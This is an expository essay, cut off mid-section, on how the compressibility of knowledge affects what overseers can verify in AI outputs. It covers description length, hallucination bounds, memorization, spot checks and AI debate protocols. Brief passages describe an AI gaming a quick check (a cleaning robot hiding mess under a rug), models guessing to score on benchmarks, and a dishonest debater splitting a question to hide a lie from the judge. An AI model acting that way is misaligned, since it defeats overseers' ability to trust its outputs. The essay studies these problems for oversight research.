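# How the compressibility of knowledge shapes what oversight can verify

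## Rules, arbitrary facts and the problem of checking them

Some knowledge follows from a short rule, and some has to be stored item by item. Compressibility is how much shorter a body of knowledge becomes when replaced by a rule that reproduces it. This matters for artificial intelligence because people now rely on AI models for answers and work that they cannot easily check. Anyone with enough patience could rederive some of those answers, but others cannot be rederived no matter how long a person tries.

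A multiplication table for the numbers 1 to 100 has 10,000 entries, as does a directory that gives each of 10,000 people a random four-digit number. The products range from 1 to 10,000 and the directory numbers from 0000 to 9999, so copying out either one entry by entry takes log2(10,000), or about 13.3 bits (yes-or-no choices), per entry and about 133,000 bits in all. But a program of a few hundred bits can reproduce the whole table by multiplying each row number by each column number. Because the directory's numbers are random, there is almost certainly no way to describe them that is much shorter than listing them all.

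If a multiplication table and a telephone directory each lose a corner, anyone who can multiply can fill in the missing products, but a guess at a missing telephone number has one chance in 10,000 of being right. A reader who sees "37 × 48 = 1,766" can also work out that it should be 1,776. A wrong digit in the directory looks like a right one, so the reader can catch and correct it only by asking the person or finding another copy.

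### Measuring what a rule saves

Description length is the number of bits needed to state something, counting both the rule and whatever the rule leaves out. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, compares three strings of 10,000 bits. The first repeats 0001, and a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin, and with overwhelming probability no program much shorter than the string will print it. The third looks random but has about four times as many 0s as 1s, so a good code can compress it to about 7,200 bits. Real data tends to be like the third string, with some regularity and a lot that the regularity doesn't explain.

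The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints the string and then halts. This length depends on the programming language, but Andrei Kolmogorov, Ray Solomonoff and Gregory Chaitin independently proved in the 1960s that switching between any two general-purpose languages changes it by at most a constant, however long the string is. The constant hardly matters for long strings but can outweigh everything else for short ones, so the Kolmogorov complexity of a single phone number means little. More seriously, no program can find the shortest program for every string, so anyone who wants an actual figure has to settle for the best compression available within some restricted set of rules.

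The minimum description length principle is the practical version. Among the candidate rules, it picks the one that makes this sum smallest:

L(rule) + L(data given rule)

L(rule) is the number of bits it takes to state the rule, and L(data given rule) is the number it takes to state what the rule gets wrong or leaves open. Grünwald's example is a table of the heights from which someone dropped an object and the time each fall took. A quadratic formula predicts the times quite well, so writing down the formula, the heights and the small deviations takes less space than writing down both columns. A higher-degree polynomial could pass through every point and leave no deviations, but it would need as many coefficients as there are points and would typically predict the time of the next fall badly.

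*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) presents the same sum as a message from Alice to Bob. Bob already has the questions, and Alice wants to send him the answers in as few bits as she can, so she sends a rule and then the corrections. For the multiplication table she sends "multiply" and no corrections, while for the directory she can send only corrections. Suppose the printer got 50 of the products wrong and Alice wants Bob to have the table exactly as printed. Each misprint adds about 27 bits, half to identify the cell and half to give its contents, and the whole message is still under 2,000 bits.

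### Exceptions, and what one already knows

Most knowledge looks like a rule with a list of exceptions. English speakers form "jumped" from "jump" by rule but have to remember that "go" becomes "went". Linguists and cognitive scientists have long argued over whether this takes one mental mechanism or two, in what is called the "past-tense debate". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) describes this mix of rules and exceptions mathematically. In the model, a fixed rule labels some of the training examples, and coin flips label the rest, which stand for facts. The learner has to apply the rule to new examples and also recall the coin-flip labels from its training examples.

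Such a learner cannot distinguish the facts from errors in the data. "Went" is an exception and a misprinted product is a mistake, but both appear in the training data as departures from the rule. Farné and colleagues can score the learner on its facts only because they recorded where each label came from, which someone with only the data would not know.

Some facts can also be derived from others. A birth date determines a person's age on any given day and the weekday of the birth, so one stored item supports many answers. *The Cost of Compression* (2026) formalizes this idea. If each base fact determines c answers through known transformations, then N answers depend on only N/c independent facts. The base facts themselves still have to be supplied. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) draws a similar line between atomic facts and the composite facts that follow from them. If Ana is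 Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, it follows that Ana is Carla's grandmother, so that fact doesn't need to be stored separately.

How compressible something is also depends on what one already knows. Suppose the directory's numbers came from a random-number generator, a short program that turns a starting value into a stream of random-looking digits. Someone who has the program and the starting value can reproduce the directory in a few lines, while everyone else has to store all 133,000 bits. Formally, this is conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description of one thing when another is already available. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a training item that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and supplies the 31-digit answer, which adds no information if one can already do the arithmetic.

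The same claim can be rule-governed for one party, who can derive it from a short rule and what they already know, and an arbitrary fact for another, who has to observe it or look it up. An AI model that has found a regularity its users never noticed could derive claims that they would have to look up, and they would have no quick way to tell its derivation from a guess.

### What a model keeps from its training

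Memorization is storing individual training examples so that the model can reproduce them. Generalization is answering correctly on cases that were not in the training data. It is impossible to tell from a correct output alone which of the two produced it, since a model can add two numbers correctly whether or not that sum was in its training data. Morris and colleagues use compression to separate them. They measure how much the trained model shortens the description of a training example, beyond what a reference model of the general pattern already provides, and count the extra reduction as memorization.

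Morris and colleagues then ruled out generalization by training models on random strings, which have no patterns to find. The models stored about 3.6 bits for each parameter (the adjustable numbers that make up a network). At that rate the directory would fill only about 37,000 parameters. They also mention a model with 8 billion parameters and a training text of about 7 terabytes. They measured the rate on much smaller models, but if it holds at this size, the model has room for about 3.6 gigabytes, or roughly one part in 2,000 of the text. It has to find patterns or leave things out, and presumably it does both. In their experiments on ordinary text, models memorized until they were full and only then began to generalize. The researchers connect this shift with grokking, a late jump in accuracy on unseen cases.

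Researchers still debate whether generalization in large neural networks consists of compression. Yang and colleagues computed a description-length measure from the training run alone and compared it with the gap between a network's performance on training images and on new ones. The two correlated strongly, at 0.9 or higher, on two standard image collections, but this doesn't show that compression makes the networks generalize.

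### Overseers

An overseer is a person or AI model that judges an AI system's outputs, either to train the system or to decide whether to rely on it. Human review of every output would be too expensive. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual solution, which is to use a cheaper AI model as a judge during training and as a monitor afterwards. This model is less accurate than careful human review and typically weaker than the system it oversees.

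Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let overseers judge AI outputs that they could not judge unaided. The definition has changed over the years. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) focuses on the limited time available for evaluation. In its example, a robot cleans an office, and the best test of its work would be for the user to spend a few hours inspecting the result. Users can't do that for every training example, so training has to rely on quicker checks, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot can pass that check by pushing the mess under the rug. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) focus instead on how to supervise systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires.

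The older version of the problem, that there is too much to check, has regained some support. The essay *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that people would understand most individual AI actions given enough time, and that the difficulty is the time each action takes multiplied by the number of actions. It concedes that for a sufficiently subtle action, taking too long to check is equivalent to being impossible to check. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human review long before the output exceeds expert understanding. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of the companies' new code.

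Bodkin and colleagues also find no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, however, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report that laboratories increasingly use AI to oversee AI, and they criticize the fact that nobody has verified the overseers.

A check can also fail because no record exists, which is not quite a shortage of budget or ability. Suppose an AI assistant tells a manager that a supplier promised over the phone to deliver on Thursday. The manager understands the claim and has all afternoon to check it, but can't do so if the call wasn't recorded and the supplier can't be reached. Bowman and colleagues allow for models that have "important knowledge or capabilities that we lack", but that phrase groups a lack of knowledge with a lack of capabilities,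 which are different problems. In the experimental design they adopt, non-experts try to get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do, and the rules deliberately remove the independent source by forbidding participants to consult experts or anything experts have written.

### Two halves of a question, and three things to keep apart

The question is both whether models generalize more reliably when the knowledge is compressible and whether overseers can check compressible claims more easily. The two answers may differ. A rule that lets a model predict an unseen case also lets an overseer recompute the answer, but only if the overseer knows the rule and has the resources to run it. Incompressible claims are not necessarily hard to check, because many of them are recorded in files that an overseer could consult.

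A claim's compressibility, the computation needed to check it and the overseer's access to a source are separate matters. A source here is a record, measurement or witness that does not depend on the AI being judged.

| Claim | Does a short rule settle it? | Computation needed | Independent source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 × 48 = 1,776 | Yes | A minute by hand | Not needed |
| The trillionth digit of pi | Yes | Very large | Stored digits from earlier runs |
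| A stranger's birthday | No | Almost none | A register, if the overseer has access |
| What two people said in private | No | Almost none | Perhaps none |

Pi is extremely compressible. A short program generates its digits, and making the program stop at the trillionth adds only about 40 bits. But running it that far takes a lot of computation, because the standard methods also produce all the earlier digits. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) gives the record as 314 trillion digits. StorageReview, the technology site that set it, ran a server for 110 days and used about 4,300 kilowatt-hours of electricity.

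Checking such a run can take far less time than doing it. For the previous record, of 300 trillion digits, Numberworld's *Records Set by y-cruncher* lists 225 days of computing and 6.14 hours of verification. The check uses a separate formula that gives digits of pi in base 16 at a chosen position without computing the earlier ones. The record stands if the formula's output matches the end of the main run and the software has confirmed that any earlier error would have carried through to the end. AI researchers look for a similar asymmetry in models, the generation-verification gap, which is how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them.

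Pi is a lucky case. People who compute the square root of 2 have to check the digits by repeating the whole calculation with a different method. For the record of 28 trillion digits, the computation took 19.4 days and the check took 19.0. The second method must also be fully independent of the first. Numberworld warns that two methods of computing the square root of pi that share a faulty square-root routine will agree with each other and both be wrong.

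A birthday, by contrast, takes fewer than nine bits to state but can't be calculated. A clerk with the right register can confirm it in minutes, while a far cleverer overseer without the register has about a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it. More computing power doesn't improve those odds, and a better argument helps only if it draws on some other record.

The private conversation is even harder to check. A report of what someone said in it is an idiosyncratic claim, one about an arbitrary fact in a particular case that has few or no independent records. A report of the supplier's promise to the AI assistant is one example. If the supplier can be found and is willing to talk, there is a witness, and the case becomes much like the birthday. If not, the manager can still check whether the report fits with everything else the firm knows. That would expose a reported promise to deliver goods the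 supplier has never stocked, but it would not show whether the supplier said Thursday or Friday.

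## What learning theory says training data can settle

An AI model whose training data never mentioned a person's birthday has about one chance in 365 of guessing it, as does an overseer without access to birth records. Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from examples, can be used to estimate how often a model is asked for a birthday missing from its training data, and therefore how often it will give a wrong date.

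Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish arbitrary facts from systematic facts, which follow from rules. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday, and their example of a systematic one is that 572 is less than 120,523. They prove that a model that predicts text well must hallucinate, or state plausible falsehoods, about arbitrary facts at a certain minimum rate. They find no statistical reason for it to hallucinate about systematic facts.

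The minimum rate depends on how many facts the training data leave out, which nobody can count directly. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing estimates the chance that the next item will be new from the share of items in a sample that appear exactly once. This works because if we remove an item at random, it will be missing from the rest of the sample only if it appeared once. The share of such items is therefore how often the removed item would have been new. A fact that appears exactly once in the training data is a singleton, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples.

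### From judging answers to giving them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". In its Arbitrary Facts model, the correct answer to each question is drawn uniformly at random from a set of possible answers, independently of all other questions. The training data contain correct answers and "I don't know" but no wrong answers. Real training data do contain wrong answers, which should only raise error rates.

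Their proof starts with an easier task than answering a question, which is classifying a given answer as valid or not. Half of the test items are valid examples of the kind found in the training data, and half are wrong answers picked at random. Any base model (a model that has only been pretrained to predict a large body of text) can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every answer. An answer is accepted if its probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible wrong answers. For a birthday, the threshold is 1/364.

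The classifier accepts a wrong date only if the model gives that date a probability above 1/364. The date makes up half of 1/364 of the test for that person, so the model produces the error more than twice as often as it appears in the test.

Suppose instead that the classifier rejects valid answers. These make up some share of real text, and a well-calibrated model puts about the same share of its own output below the threshold. Hardly any of that output can be valid, because each question has only one right date besides "I don't know", and a response below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/364. Almost all the rest must be errors. Putting the two cases together gives:

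err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the model's error rate when it answers, err_iiv is its error rate as an "Is-It-Valid" classifier, |V| is the number of valid responses to a question, and δ measures miscalibration.

For someone who never appears in the training data, the classifier is wrong half the time. The person's birthday is independent of everything the model has seen, so it can be treated as if it were drawn at random after training, and no classifier fixed beforehand can beat a coin flip on average. For example, if a model spreads its probability evenly, each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold, and the classifier rejects every date, including the right one. Doubling the classifier's error rate of one half gives the model an error rate of nearly 1 on such questions. The singleton rate estimates how often they come up.

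### The bound for birthdays

The full theorem holds for any training method, with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

- err is the probability that the base model responds with an error, over questions as they occur in the training data.
- sr is the singleton rate, the number of questions that appear with an answer exactly once, divided by N.
- min|E| is the number of plausible wrong answers to whichever question has the fewest. The 2 above it counts the valid responses, which are the right answer and "I don't know".
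- N is the number of training examples, and ln N is its natural logarithm.
- δ is the miscalibration, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model.

Suppose a corpus has 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people who appear only once. Then sr is 0.20. With 364 wrong dates per person, the second term is about 0.005, and the third is about 0.015. If δ is zero, the base model gets at least about 18% of birthday questions wrong.

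The bound is close to the best possible. Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learner that memorizes every birthday it has seen and picks dates at random for everyone else. In this example, it errs at most about 20.1% of the time, and never about a singleton, because it has memorized that person's birthday. The errors the theorem guarantees are about people the model has never seen, not people it has seen only once. The number of singletons only indicates how many unseen people there are.

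The guarantee also needs a lot of data. With the same singleton rate and a million examples, the bound drops to about 8%, and with 100,000 it falls below zero and guarantees nothing.

### Calibration

A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days when the forecast is a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. The δ in the theorem is a much weaker requirement. It compares the share of the model's own responses that have a probability above a single threshold, 1/min|E|, with the share of real examples that do. A model that gives every possible response the same probability passes this test even if it has learned nothing.

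Pretraining tends to make δ small. If δ were large, one could improve the model's predictions by multiplying every probability above the threshold by the same factor and rescaling so that all the probabilities still add up to 1, which would mean that training had stopped too early. In OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the base model was well calibrated and the model after reinforcement learning was less so.

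The word "must" in the title of the 2024 paper therefore applies only to calibrated models. A model that never hallucinates is easy to build. It could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and reply "I don't know" to everything else, but it would predict ordinary text very badly.

### What the bound leaves open

A base model outputs "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears in its training text. Post-training, which turns it into a usable assistant, can make it do so more often, though it becomes somewhat less calibrated. The theorem sets no minimum error rate for a model after post-training, and it doesn't cover models that can look things up. Kalai and Vempala point out that even a database built only from the training data could help, since a model may not retain what was in that data.

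Most papers should appear in the training data more than once, because authors list them on their own pages and indexes and libraries list them again. The bound therefore gives no reason for a model to invent references. Models have invented them anyway, and Kalai and Vempala mention lawyers who had to pay a $5,000 fine for submitting made-up cases. The two researchers suspect that limited capacity is one of the causes, because a network has to fit much more than titles into its parameters.

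Errors about systematic facts also need another explanation, because a model may fail to learn a rule, or be unable to run it, even when its training data is enough to determine the rule. In May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 every time, although counting letters follows a simple rule. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spelled the word out one letter at a time and got the right answer, 1. Kalai and colleagues attributed the failure to a poor model, partly because language models read text in chunks of several letters. They also list questions that are too hard to compute, such as a request to decrypt a message without the key. A short program could in principle try every key, but it would not finish with any realistic amount of computing.

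Post-training could remove many of the birthday errors, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models works against this. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded answers this way. A model with a search tool has the same incentive to guess whenever the search finds nothing.

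Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a 90% threshold, a wrong answer loses nine points, so a random guess at someone's birthday loses almost nine on average. Their argument about incentives is sound, but they don't test how much changing the grading changes a model's error rate.

Other theorems, based on computability theory, claim that hallucination is inevitable for any model. They show that for some set of correct answers, every model errs on infinitely many questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, reply that an infinite set of questions can still have a tiny probability of coming up, and prove that enough good training data can make the probability of an error as close to zero as one likes. This is compatible with the singleton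 bound, because a large enough sample of a fixed set of facts has no singletons left. But the amount of data needed may be very large. Kalai and Vempala note that in many collections where a few items are very common and most are rare, a constant share appears exactly once no matter how large the collection grows.

### Between a rule and an arbitrary fact

The 2024 proof assumes that, once the training data are known, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Few real facts are quite that arbitrary. Kalai and Vempala leave out people who eat the same lunch every day, for example, because a model could learn the habit. They also assume that unseen statements are equally likely to turn up in future text. *Innovation* (2026) shows that without this second assumption, the bound weakens as the corpus grows, and for a large enough corpus it guarantees nothing.

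Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, add a middle category between the statements a model has seen and the mass of arbitrary ones, which are nearly all false. They suppose there is a frontier of unseen statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. A new chemical formula with some desired property might be on the frontier. Under the original assumptions, a model would essentially never state a new truth about the facts in question. With a frontier it can, but it also produces falsehoods, on average one for every discovery if each frontier statement has a 50% chance of being true, and nine if the chance is 10%.

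The singleton rate limits discoveries as well as hallucinations, since both come from the same set of unseen statements. Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models on materials data and on DNA sequences while varying the share of singletons, and the models made more discoveries when that share was higher. The effect weakened when repeated training made the models less calibrated. An overseer can't tell which of these proposals are correct from the training data alone, because by definition the data don't settle whether any of them is correct, so someone has to make the material or run the assay.

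### One network for rules and facts

The theorems about singletons concern facts with no rule behind them. The Rules-and-Facts model of Farné and colleagues shows when one network can learn both a rule and facts like these. Each training example is a list of random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. The rule, called the "teacher", multiplies each number by a hidden weight, adds the results and takes the sign as the label. Coin flips set a share ε of the labels instead, and these are the facts.

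Farné and colleagues measure two errors. The memorization error is the share of coin-flip labels in the training data that the trained network gets wrong. The generalization error is the share of new examples on which the network disagrees with the teacher. Blind guessing gives an error rate of one half on both.

The simplest network has one adjustable weight per input number, like the teacher, so it can't both learn the rule perfectly and recall all the coin flips. If it found the teacher's weights exactly, it would still get half the coin flips wrong. Regularization, a penalty on large weights, controls the trade-off. With almost no penalty, the network recalls as many coin flips as it can. As the penalty grows, its recall steadily worsens, while its accuracy on the rule improves up to a point and then declines.

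Spare capacity changes this. Farné and colleagues analyse very wide networks in which the first layer stays random and only the last layer learns, a setup mathematically equivalent to what statisticians call kernel regression. Two numbers determine how such a network behaves in their model. One, μ₁, is the strength of its linear part, which can line up with the teacher. The other, μ⋆, is the strength of everything nonlinear, which gives it room to store individual labels. For training that minimizes squared error, a network can recall every coin flip and also learn the rule as well as any network of this kind when

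μ₁/μ⋆ = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

If 10% of the labels are coin flips, the ratio is about 1.03, so the two parts should be almost equally strong. With a larger ratio, the network can learn the rule equally well, but only under a penalty that makes it forget some of the facts. With a smaller ratio, it remembers all the facts but learns the rule less well. At the right ratio and with about 2.2 training examples per input number, the network recalls every coin-flip label and misapplies the rule in 20.8% of new cases. No method could get below 20.1% with that little data, so perfect recall raises the error by at most 0.7 percentage points here.

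As the training set grows, the error of these networks falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, while the error of an ideal learner falls in inverse proportion to the number itself. Cutting the error tenfold therefore takes the networks 100 times as much data, but the ideal learner only ten times as much. The ideal learner only has to recover the rule, though, and Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network could learn as fast while also memorizing the facts.

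They also tried real pictures from the CIFAR-10 collection. The rule was that cats were labelled +1 and dogs −1, and the facts were random labels given to individual automobiles. When the network's internal features were fixed in advance, the trade-off persisted. They then trained networks on 6,144 pictures, 1,228 of them automobiles, froze the learned features, and refitted only the last layer under different penalties. With a four-layer network, the version best at telling new cats from new dogs still gave all 1,228 automobiles their assigned labels. A two-layer network with learned features got some of the automobile labels wrong, and one with random features got many more wrong.

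This is good evidence that learned features can ease the conflict, but the test may have been easier than the problem in the theory. In the mathematical model the learner can't tell which labels are facts, whereas a network could learn to treat automobiles separately because they don't look like cats or dogs.

### When rare cases have to be memorized

A label chosen by coin flip doesn't help predict anything else, but many examples that look just as isolated do, because they are the only specimens of some rare kind. Vitaly Feldman made this argument in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019), using a testable definition of memorization. A learner has memorized an example's label if it gives that label after training on the whole dataset but probably wouldn't if that example were left out.

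Suppose a set of labelled bird photographs includes many species that appear only once, and some of those single photographs have the wrong label. A learner that treated all the single photographs as noise would fail on most later photographs of those species, which are each rare but together may account for a good part of what people photograph. Feldman shows that to get close to the lowest achievable error on such "long-tailed" data, a learner may have to memorize labels that look worthless, and it can't keep only the correct ones. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorization, notes that a mislabelled example and a valuable specimen of a rare group are statistically indistinguishable during training.

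A stored photograph of a bittern helps a model recognize other bitterns, whereas a stored birthday only answers questions about one person. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, argue that memorized rare examples can also help with new cases that combine their features. Storing many isolated examples may therefore improve a model's performance on unseen cases. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), says it is unclear how far the theoretical results extend to ordinary datasets and warns that when many labels are wrong, memorizing them can make a model worse.

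### The checker in the proof

Like an overseer, the classifier in the proof by Kalai and colleagues decides whether to accept an answer. When the answer is a birthday missing from the training data, it does no better than chance. The same is true of any judge that learned from the same data, however capable, so a second AI model with the same training text and no way to look anything up can't help with these questions.

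The theorem doesn't cover an overseer who checks the model's answers against a register. The singleton rate describes the model's training data, whereas the overseer's records may contain birthdays the model never saw and lack others that it did. If the model saw someone's date of birth in an obituary in a small local newspaper, it may answer correctly, but an overseer without access to the newspaper can't tell the answer from a guess by looking at it.

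Calibration could help a little here. A well-calibrated base model gives a probability of about 1/365 to a date it is guessing and nearly 1 to a date it has memorized, so someone who can read its probabilities can often tell the two apart. But post-training can make those probabilities less accurate, and a memorized date will still be wrong if the obituary it came from was wrong.

For rule-governed claims, the theorems describe when a model can learn the rule, but not whether an overseer knows it. Farné and colleagues can compute the generalization error only because they chose the teacher's hidden weights.

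## What an overseer can establish by argument, and what needs a source

An overseer can sometimes catch errors in rule-governed claims without knowing the rule. Take a table of 10,000 four-digit numbers in which entry x is 37 times x, keeping only the last four digits. Entry 1,204 is 4,548 and entry 3,377 is 4,949. The table looks about as random as the telephone directory, but its entries constrain one another. If f(x) stands for entry x, and sums also keep only their last four digits, then for any x and r

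f(x) + f(r) = f(x + r)

For example, entries 1,204 and 3,377 are 4,548 and 4,949. Their sum is 9,497, which is also entry 4,581 (1,204 + 3,377). Someone who doesn't know that the multiplier is 37 can still pick x and r at random, look up entries x, r and x + r, and check whether they add up.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld introduced this test around 1990. A trial always fails when exactly one of its three entries is wrong. If 1% of the table is wrong, at least 2.9% of trials contain exactly one wrong entry, however the errors are arranged, so 100 trials have about a 95% chance of exposing a problem. Conversely, if a share δ of all possible trials fail, and δ is below 2/9, then some exact additive rule matches at least 1 − 2δ of the entries.

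The test can't identify the rule, since a table of multiples of 38 would also pass every trial. But f(1) determines every other value, so the overseer then only has to establish f(1) in some other way.

The overseer can use the same equation to correct wrong entries. To find the right value at x, the overseer picks a random r and computes f(x + r) − f(r). Each lookup lands on a random entry, so if 1% of the table is wrong, both are right at least 98% of the time. This holds even if someone deliberately falsified entry x. Repeating the calculation five times and taking the majority answer brings the chance of a mistake below one in 10,000.

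In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds found a similar shortcut for matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Suppose an AI model multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B, and reports the product C. Recomputing AB by the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. The overseer can instead pick a vector r of 1,000 random 0s and 1s, compute Br and then A(Br), and compare the result with Cr. This takes about three million steps. If C is right, A(Br) and Cr always agree.

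If C is wrong, AB − C has a nonzero entry d in some row i and column j. Changing the jth number in r from 0 to 1 changes the ith entry of (AB − C)r by d, so at most one of the two choices can make that entry zero. A wrong product therefore passes one round with probability at most 1/2, and all 20 rounds with probability at most 1 in 1,048,576. The 20 rounds take about 60 million steps in total.

### Spot checks on an arbitrary list

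The telephone directory has no such equation, so an overseer has to compare its entries with a source. If 1% of the 10,000 entries are false, checking 300 at random has about a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one false entry. The 100 trials on the multiplication table also used 300 entries, but they needed no source.

The spot check also establishes less. If all 300 numbers are right, the overseer can be fairly confident that under 1% of the directory is false, but can't confirm or correct any particular unchecked entry. The check would miss a single falsified number 97% of the time.

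People can add redundancy to an arbitrary list. Card issuers compute the last digit of a card number from the other digits, so a shop can catch most typing errors without calling the bank. But the digit only helps if whoever computed it had the right number, and a forger can compute a matching digit for a false number.

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) study how often an overseer has to consult a source, such as a database or a person's judgement, when a single untrusted AI model reports the result of a long computation that itself consulted the source many times. Cryptographic proofs can convince the overseer that the model computed correctly from the answers it recorded, but they don't show whether the source actually gave those answers.

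How many answers the overseer must check depends on the structure of the source and on how many errors the result can tolerate. If the source is a random list and one changed answer could flip the result, as with the name of the one customer who complained, the overseer has to check every answer, which saves no work. If the result would stay the same with up to a share ε of the answers wrong, as with a vote won by a wide margin, the overseer only needs to check a random sample whose size is proportional to 1/ε.

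A source is easiest to check when it follows a low-degree polynomial, a formula that uses only low powers of its variables. Two different formulas of this kind agree at only a small share of points, so one query to the source at a random point will almost certainly expose a false formula. Chen and colleagues point out that any database can be extended into such a polynomial. Arbitrary facts still take work to check, because the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the database, and someone the overseer trusts must have read the whole database to compute it.

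### Debate between AI models

Many claims follow from rules, but by a derivation too long for any judge to read. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI models argue about such claims. Each model states an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and a human judge rewards the model that gave the most true and useful information. The proposal depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which the researchers treat as a question to test by experiment.

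In their example, Alice, one of the debaters, claims that there are 78,499 primes up to a million, one more than there really are. The judge can't count them but can ask her how many there are up to 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half of the range must be wrong, and Bob, the other debater, points to that half. Alice has to split it again, and after 20 halvings the judge only has to check whether a single number is prime.

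Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, makes this idea precise. In this version, the human judge is replaced by a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, the program can solve the problems in the class P. With one AI model proposing answers, it can settle those in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. Irving and colleagues prove that with two debaters who play perfectly, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

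The judge also has to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a computation made of simple logical steps called gates. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. For a computation with a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check it. However, some of the values the judge reads may be part of the original input, and the theorem assumes that the judge reads them correctly.

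### What the debate theorems assume

The 2018 theorem puts no limit on the debaters' computing power, so an honest debater might need an impossibly long time to defend a true answer. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives protocols in which the honest debater needs little more computing than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited power. One debater writes out every step of the computation, the other disputes one step, and the judge checks only that step. If the step depends on something outside the computation, the judge consults an oracle, which stands for human judgement but also for search results or camera and sensor readings. The number of these queries stays constant however long the computation is.

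One example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice excludes a study and estimates that three-quarters of human raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to her estimate. The "constant" number of queries can still be large. It grows with the square of K, a measure of how strongly the final result depends on small changes in the oracle's probabilities, and even when K is 1, the published protocol requires millions of ratings for the disputed step. The researchers presumably chose constants that keep the proof simple.

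Two other assumptions matter more for arbitrary facts. The debaters must be able to predict the oracle's answers, and a person with enough time must be able to verify the full written argument. So debate can greatly reduce how often the judge consults the oracle, but the oracle must still be available if the answer depends on an outside fact.

A dishonest debater may also split an easy question into parts that neither debater can settle. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x isn't prime, but no published method would find its factors in a reasonable time. To argue that x is prime, Alice divides the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that each contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but he can't tell which one to dispute. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it came up in earlier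 experiments with debate.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, deal with this problem by giving Bob an easier job. He only states a probability for each of Alice's claims. Alice has to pick a claim for which his probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this process on that claim, and human judgement settles the final round. In the factoring example, Bob can give each interval a 10% chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can't reliably exploit his errors.

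The drawback is that some true arguments lose. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice must be able to answer every question that comes up, and her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when each supporting claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρ × ε. If two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most studies find this is stable with ρ = 4. If a conclusion depends on 1,000 claims all being true, ρ is 1,000, because an error in any one of them overturns it.

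The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice shrinks as ρ grows, so the protocol suits conclusions with a lot of overlapping evidence better than long derivations. This is a slight drawback, because rules supply derivations. The July 2026 version corrects an earlier definition of stability that had made the main theorem wrong.

### Two worlds that differ in one fact

These protocols shrink a dispute to a small question that the judge can answer. Suppose the question is whether the supplier in the unrecorded phone call promised delivery on Thursday or Friday.

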